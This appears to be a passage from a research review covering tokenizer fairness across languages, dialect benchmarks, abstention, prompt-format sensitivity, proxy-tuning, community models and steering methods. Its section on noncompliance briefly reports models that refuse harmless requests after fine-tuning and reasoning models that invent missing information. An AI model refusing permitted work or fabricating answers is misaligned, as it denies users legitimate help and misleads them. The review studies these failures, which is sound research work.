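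The researchers pretrained models on six languages and then fine-tuned them on Urdu, whose script was new to the models. A standard tokenizer used about six times as many tokens for Urdu as FlexiTokens did. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, FlexiTokens scored 57.3% in Urdu and the standard tokenizer 54.1%. But a much cruder model that cuts text into equal chunks scored 57.1%, so flexible cutting added almost nothing to accuracy here. Flexible cutting helped more in translation from English to Hindi, where FlexiTokens scored 61.5, equal chunks 58.6 and the standard tokenizer 50.0.

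When the researchers increased compression by raising the English target from three bytes per token to ten, average accuracy in identifying a text's topic fell from 72.6% to 53.8%. They warn that the method may not suit Semitic languages such as Arabic and Hebrew, in which vowels come between the consonants of a root. All the models had fewer than 400 million parameters and did little better than chance on exam-style questions, so it's unclear how the method would work in a large chatbot.

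### Do more tokens mean worse answers?

Both methods are based on the assumption that splitting text into more pieces worsens the model's performance as well as raising the customer's bill. In *The Token Tax*, a paper for the AfricaNLP 2026 workshop, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect on performance in 16 African languages. They compared tokens per word with accuracy on multiple-choice questions for ten models and five subjects, making 50 comparisons.

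In all 50 comparisons, accuracy was lower in languages with more tokens per word. The link was statistically significant in 24 of them, and in 12 after correcting for multiple comparisons. The steepest drop was for Llama 3.1 405B on microeconomics, where each extra token per word was associated with a fall of 18.5 percentage points.

This doesn't prove that the tokenizer is the cause. Languages with little training text get both poor tokenization and poorly trained models, and Lundin and colleagues say they can't separate the two effects. Their results suggest that other factors matter a lot. The gap between English and the African languages was 34 points for DeepSeek V3 but 23 for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with the same tokenizer. OpenAI's o1, another reasoning model, had the smallest gap, at 15 points. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the gap may be smaller now.

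Lundin and colleagues also estimate that doubling the number of tokens would quadruple the cost of training. This estimate is too high for most real models because, as Serval points out, only part of the computation grows with the square of the text's length.

### Fairness and efficiency

Making a tokenizer fairer could make it less efficient, since every vocabulary entry for Khmer takes a place that could have gone to English. Lee and colleagues tested this by training four language models on the same text in 11 languages used in Southeast Asia, each with a different way of cutting text:

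- Standard byte-pair encoding, as described above.
- Parity-aware byte-pair encoding, which chooses each merge to help whichever language currently has the worst compression.
- MYTE, a method that Ahia co-wrote, which gives short codes to meaningful parts of words.
- The Byte Latent Transformer, which cuts text where the next byte is hard to predict.

| Method | Tokens relative to English | Training tokens (billions) | Training time (hours) | English sentence completion (%) | Cause and effect, several languages (%) | Translation from English (BLEU score) |
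|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.73 | 72 | 68 | 54.4 | 61.0 | 13.4 |
| Parity-aware | 1.24 | 82 | 87 | 53.2 | 58.7 | 11.4 |
| MYTE | 1.23 | 269 | 300 | 44.5 | 54.9 | 14.8 |
| Byte Latent Transformer | 2.87 | 42 | 160 | 44.8 | 53.3 | 10.8 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that fairness and efficiency are "not fundamentally at odds", and recommend the parity-aware method as a default. It removes most of the disparity with modest drawbacks. Training took 28% longer than with the standard method, and average scores were lower on every test, though always by less than three points.

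MYTE was about as fair and the best at translation, but it used nearly four times as many tokens as the standard method. A ratio close to 1 can just mean that English now needs more tokens too.

The Byte Latent Transformer splits text in every script by the same rule and was the least fair of the four, which gives MAGNET some indirect support. But Lee and colleagues didn't test MAGNET or FlexiTokens, and according to Lundin and colleagues, such methods aren't yet standard in large models. The more conventional approach in *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (2026) may be easier for companies to adopt. It keeps an ordinary vocabulary but divides it into a part for each language, and each part's compression is within 4% of that of a tokenizer for that language alone.

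### Dialects

Lower token costs are of little use if the model's answers are wrong. *DIALECTBENCH* (Faisal, Ahia and colleagues, 2024) collects tests for 281 dialects and closely related languages, covering ten tasks such as translation and reading comprehension. It groups them into 40 clusters to compare each dialect with the main variety of its own language as well as with English.

Reading comprehension scores ranged from 29.0 for Southern Sotho to 53.4 for standard English. Differences within a cluster could also be large. When models learned topic classification only from English examples, scores for other varieties averaged 12.5% below those for the main variety in their cluster, and 60.6% below in the Kurdish cluster.

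Some of this may come from the tests, which Faisal and colleagues took from many existing datasets. These vary in quality and subject, so a low score may reflect a bad dataset. The models are also old. Most were small and needed fine-tuning for each task, and the most capable was Mistral 7B from 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how well current chatbots handle dialects.

### Knowing when not to answer

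A model that knows less in Bengali than in English could at least abstain instead of guessing. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of abstention, which is separate from declining inappropriate requests, in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*. They counted a decision as correct if the model abstained when its answer would have been wrong, or answered when it would have been right.

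Existing methods, mostly developed in English, worked much worse in languages with little training text. The paper's headline figure is a gap of up to 20.5 percentage points between high-resource and low-resource languages, measured on Aya-13B, a model designed for many languages. Some gaps were larger on GPT-4, where one method made the right decision 78.9% of the time in high-resource languages and 47.3% in low-resource ones.

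Feng and colleagues had the model propose an answer, write three paragraphs of feedback on it in languages related to that of the question, and then decide whether the answer was true, abstaining if not. On general-knowledge questions in low-resource languages, GPT-4's decisions were correct 67.8% of the time with this method, compared with 63.1% with feedback in random languages and 61.7% with feedback only in English. Using related languages therefore seems to matter, although GPT-4 still did 10.7 points better in high-resource languages.

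The non-English questions are machine translations, so translation errors may account for part of the gap. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and newer models may be better at identifying which Bengali or Tamil questions they can't answer correctly. Another drawback is that the remedy requires three extra paragraphs per question, often in the languages that take the most tokens.

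## Testing and steering how models answer

A model's score on a test depends partly on how the tester lays out the questions. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the spacing, punctuation, capital letters and list numbering in the prompts given to a model. One task was to sort short passages by the kind of stereotype they dealt with, such as race or religion. Accuracy rose from 4.3% to 82.6% when spaces replaced the colons after the labels "passage" and "answer".

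Sclar and colleagues built a tool called FormatSpread to measure this problem:

1. A set of rules divides a prompt's layout into parts, such as the label "Passage", the colon after it and the gap before the next label.
2. The program makes new formats by changing those parts but never the words, so every version means the same thing.
3. It tries the formats on small batches of questions. Half of the testing budget goes to finding the best format and half to finding the worst, and promising candidates get more of the tests.
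4. It reports the lowest and highest accuracy. The difference between them is the spread.

With 320 formats and a budget of 51,200 answers, this method came within one percentage point of the true spread, while dividing the tests equally among the formats came within four.

Across 53 tasks, the median spread was 7.5 points with only ten formats per task. The best-known figure is a spread of 76 points on Llama 2 13B, a Meta model from 2023. A wider search later found a spread of almost 88 points on the largest Llama 2 model. GPT-3.5 varied less, with a median spread of 6.4 points, but its spread on the worst task was still 56 points.

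Formatting could also change which model looked better. When either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B beat the other by at least two points, switching to another format reversed the result by at least two points about 14% of the time. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so testers couldn't solve the problem by agreeing on a single format. Sclar and colleagues recommended publishing a range of scores across formats.

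### Are newer models steadier?

Larger commercial models had improved a lot by 2025. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk et al., 2025) measured an average spread of 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 on ten tasks of the same kind, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B, two small open models. Even the large models varied by 8 to 10 points on some tasks, but models in use in late 2026 may vary even less.

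The simplest remedy is to ask the same question in several formats and take the most common answer. This reduced GPT-4.1's average spread to 1.8 points and DeepSeek's to 2.8, but each extra format requires another answer from the model. A cheaper method, batch calibration, corrects a model's general preference for particular answers. It significantly reduced the spread on six of eight small models and raised accuracy on all eight. But it assumes the correct answers are fairly evenly distributed, and its performance dropped more than that of the other methods when 90% of the correct answers were the same.

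Fine-tuning on a variety of formats significantly reduced the spread on only one of the eight models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis (Sadrieh, 2026), offers a possible reason. When a model was trained on several phrasings of the same instruction, 57% of its adjustable parameters were pushed in opposite directions by at least two phrasings. Resolving these conflicts during training nearly halved the variation on individual questions in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy.

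Some of the apparent sensitivity to format comes from the scoring. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four models on seven tasks and found that much of the difference in accuracy depended on whether a program could read the answer. The program can mark a correct answer wrong because it is in the wrong place, even though a person might accept the same reply.

### When a model should decline

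Sometimes a model should not answer at all, however the question is laid out. *The Art of Saying No* (2024), by Faeze Brahman, Kumar, Balachandran and others, studied noncompliance, meaning a model's declining to do all or part of what a user asked. Most earlier work on refusals concerned dangerous requests. Brahman and colleagues also covered several other kinds:

- Incomplete requests leave out something the model needs. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, give the example of a user who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight.
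- Unsupported requests ask for something the model can't do, such as asking a text-only model to describe a sound recording.
- Indeterminate requests have no settled answer, such as whether free will exists.

A flat refusal would be a poor response to most of these. The model should ask the dog's owner how much the dog weighs, and the person with the free will question probably wants to hear the main positions.

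Brahman and colleagues tested models on about 1,000 prompts, most written by a language model. Models rarely complied with the unsafe requests but complied more often with the other kinds, according to *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (2024). This may be because companies have focused on training models to refuse dangerous requests.

A model that refuses everything never complies when it shouldn't, so the hard part of teaching models to decline is keeping them useful. *Know Your Limits*, a 2024 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, including Feng and Tsvetkov, reports that when Brahman and colleagues fine-tuned all of a model's weights on examples of noncompliance, the model refused harmless requests and lost some of its general abilities. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, reduced both problems while still improving noncompliance.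 Training on pairs of better and worse replies also reduced mistaken refusals, though Wen and colleagues warn that it can increase them if the pairs favour caution.

Kirichenko and colleagues, at Meta, reused parts of this dataset in a much larger test of more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They also modelled their automatic grader's instructions on Brahman's. Among the 20 models they tested, larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they came from, and often invented the missing information. The models rarely abstained when they should have answered, so on these questions they mainly erred by being too willing to answer. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

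*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) looks at how models phrase refusals. It separates refusals that cite company policy from those that cite ethics, because citing policy presents the limit as someone else's decision.

### Proxy-tuning

Fine-tuning a very large model is expensive, and outsiders can't do it at all if the company keeps the weights private. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, found a way to get much of the benefit by fine-tuning only a small model. At each step, they compare the small model's logits, its raw scores for each possible next token, before and after fine-tuning. They then add the difference to the large model's logits:

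large untuned model + (small tuned model − small untuned model)

Suppose a user asks whether people use only 10% of their brains, and the next token can only be "Yes" or "No". With invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

| | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Large untuned model | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Small tuned model | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Small untuned model | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Combined score | 2.0 | 3.5 |

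Fine-tuning lowered the small model's score for "Yes" by 1.0 and raised its score for "No" by 1.5. Applying the same changes to the large model's scores, without changing its weights, turns a 73% chance of "Yes" into an 82% chance of "No".

Liu and colleagues used two 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models to steer the 70-billion-parameter version, a method called proxy-tuning. On average, this closed 88% of the gap between the untuned 70B model and Meta's chat version. When the prompt was a list of hateful statements about a group, the untuned model gave a toxic reply 67% of the time, and the proxy-tuned model never did.

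The results behind the average varied widely by task. On arithmetic word problems, proxy-tuning raised accuracy from 9.6% to 32.0%, but the chat version scored 51.8%. On an open-ended test of truthfulness, proxy-tuning beat the chat version, so it closed more than 100% of the gap. It was less useful for programming, where the proxy-tuned 13B model solved 65.7% of one set of problems, while the small programming model solved 68.9% by itself.

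The method also requires the models to share a vocabulary and the company to provide logits, which many companies don't do. In a small experiment with GPT-3.5, Liu and colleagues improved answers about recent events using scores for only the five most likely tokens. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) combines the models' predictions byte by byte. In its experiments, small OLMo 2 models steered Llama 3.1 8B, and the combination consistently beat both the untuned Llama model and the small tuned one.

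Han shares credit for proxy-tuning with several people outside Tsvetkov's group. Liu and others had published the underlying arithmetic in 2021, and Choi and Smith co-authored the 2024 paper.

### Community models

Training a model on people's preferences tends to push it towards an average person who may not exist. Pluralistic alignment tries to make models reflect the values of many groups instead. In *Modular Pluralism* (2024), Feng, Park, Tsvetkov and others fine-tuned six copies of a small model, Mistral 7B, on the partisan news and Reddit collections from Feng's 2023 study of political bias. Each of these community models comments on a user's question, and a larger model uses the comments in one of three modes:

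- In Overton mode, the large model summarizes all the comments to show the range of reasonable views.
- In steerable mode, it chooses the comment that best fits a value or group the user has named, and bases its answer on that.
- In distributional mode, it calculates the probability of each possible answer separately for each comment, then takes a weighted average. The weights could be the shares of Democrats, Republicans and independents among registered voters. The aim is for the model's probabilities to match the split of opinion in a real population.

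The first mode covered more of the relevant values than asking a model for diverse perspectives, which often produced a stiff "on one hand, on the other" reply. But even with the community models' help, ChatGPT's answers covered only about 29% of the values listed in the test. On average, a community model's comment had only about a 51% chance of appearing anywhere in the large model's final answer.

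In steerable mode, the models had to predict how Americans of a particular party, religion or income would answer survey questions. ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 56.4%. Across the models, the gains were largest for political party, which makes sense because the community models were trained on partisan text.

The choice of communities mattered even more in distributional mode. The system reduced the mismatch between its answers and those in surveys from around the world by 25.8% for the United States but only 9.3% for Nigeria. With an untuned Llama 2 13B, the mismatch for Nigeria increased. Adding one model trained on descriptions of African culture reduced the mismatch for Nigeria and Kenya by an average of 6.7%, without harming the results for unrelated countries.

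### Who chooses the communities?

That fix depends on someone noticing that Africa is missing and deciding that one model can represent the whole continent. Someone also has to set the weights in distributional mode. Text is also an imperfect stand-in for a community, since people who post on Reddit differ from people who don't, and many people belong to several groups at once.

Feng and his co-authors acknowledge that hateful groups might want models of their own and that a badly chosen pool could reinforce stereotypes. They propose screening out models built for malicious purposes and continuing to add communities. Adding a missing group to this system is easier than retraining a single model, but whoever runs the system still decides which communities to include.

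In *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that most users have no say in how the leading models turn out, because a few similar teams at large companies build them. If many parties each contributed a model, groups with little money could add what they need without persuading a company that it would be profitable.

They describe four ways for models to work together. A system can send each question to the most suitable model, have models read each other's text, combine their logits as proxy-tuning does, or merge their weights. In earlier work, Feng had models with different gaps in their knowledge check each other's answers and abstain when the checks failed.

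Feng and colleagues argue against continuing to improve a single model because this is costly, new training can damage old skills, and some private text should never go into a shared model. They also argue that no single model was best at everything. That claim relies on rankings from November 2024, but their argument about who gets a say doesn't depend on them. They respond to the idea of many groups contributing to one model by pointing out that companies have commercial reasons to keep development closed, while more than 1.2 million models were already openly available in January 2025.

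They also admit that industry has barely adopted these methods and that most people can't train a model. They propose software that would let a user describe a complaint in a few sentences, then collect data and train a new model for them. This would make training a model easier, but the user would have to trust the software to interpret the complaint correctly.

Research on collaboration has since become more practical. *MoCo* (2026) is a toolkit for comparing methods at all four levels, and one of its tests counts the problems that a group of models can solve but no single member can. *Compositional RL* (2026) measures how much each model adds to different groups and trains models to add more. It also points out that many systems with several "agents" are one model playing several roles. Such a system may divide up the work well, but it does little to bring in other people's values.

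### Unreliable steering

Kumar's group at Ohio State has tested some other popular ways to change a model's behaviour without retraining it. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) examined three methods that their inventors had tried on only a few models. It tested them on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters.

The first method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual. A model processes text in a series of layers, and DoLa favours tokens whose probability rises most between an earlier layer and the last one. On a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, DoLa raised the original Llama 7B's accuracy from 26% to 32%. It made little or no difference to most of the other models, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39%. DoLa is based on the idea that factual knowledge emerges gradually, but in these models the right and wrong answers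 tended to become likely at the same layer. Da Silva and colleagues also found a scoring error in the original work that had exaggerated the gains.

The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, are meant to replace worked examples. They record a model's internal activity while it reads examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, then insert that pattern when the model is given a new question without examples. Da Silva and colleagues compared the resulting accuracy with the same model's accuracy after reading five examples. The table shows the share of model-task combinations in which each method reached at least half, and at least 90%, of that five-example accuracy.

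| Method | Reached half | Reached 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, original settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% |

Task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven larger models. But Da Silva and colleagues couldn't find a feature of the models that explained the failures, so users would have to test each new model and task separately. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes similar problems with a related method, which can have the opposite of the intended effect on some prompts and produce worse text when applied strongly.

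Proxy-tuning changes a model's final scores without changing its internal activity. Da Silva and colleagues didn't test it, but their warning about testing too few models also applies to it, because its main experiments in 2024 all used the Llama 2 family.
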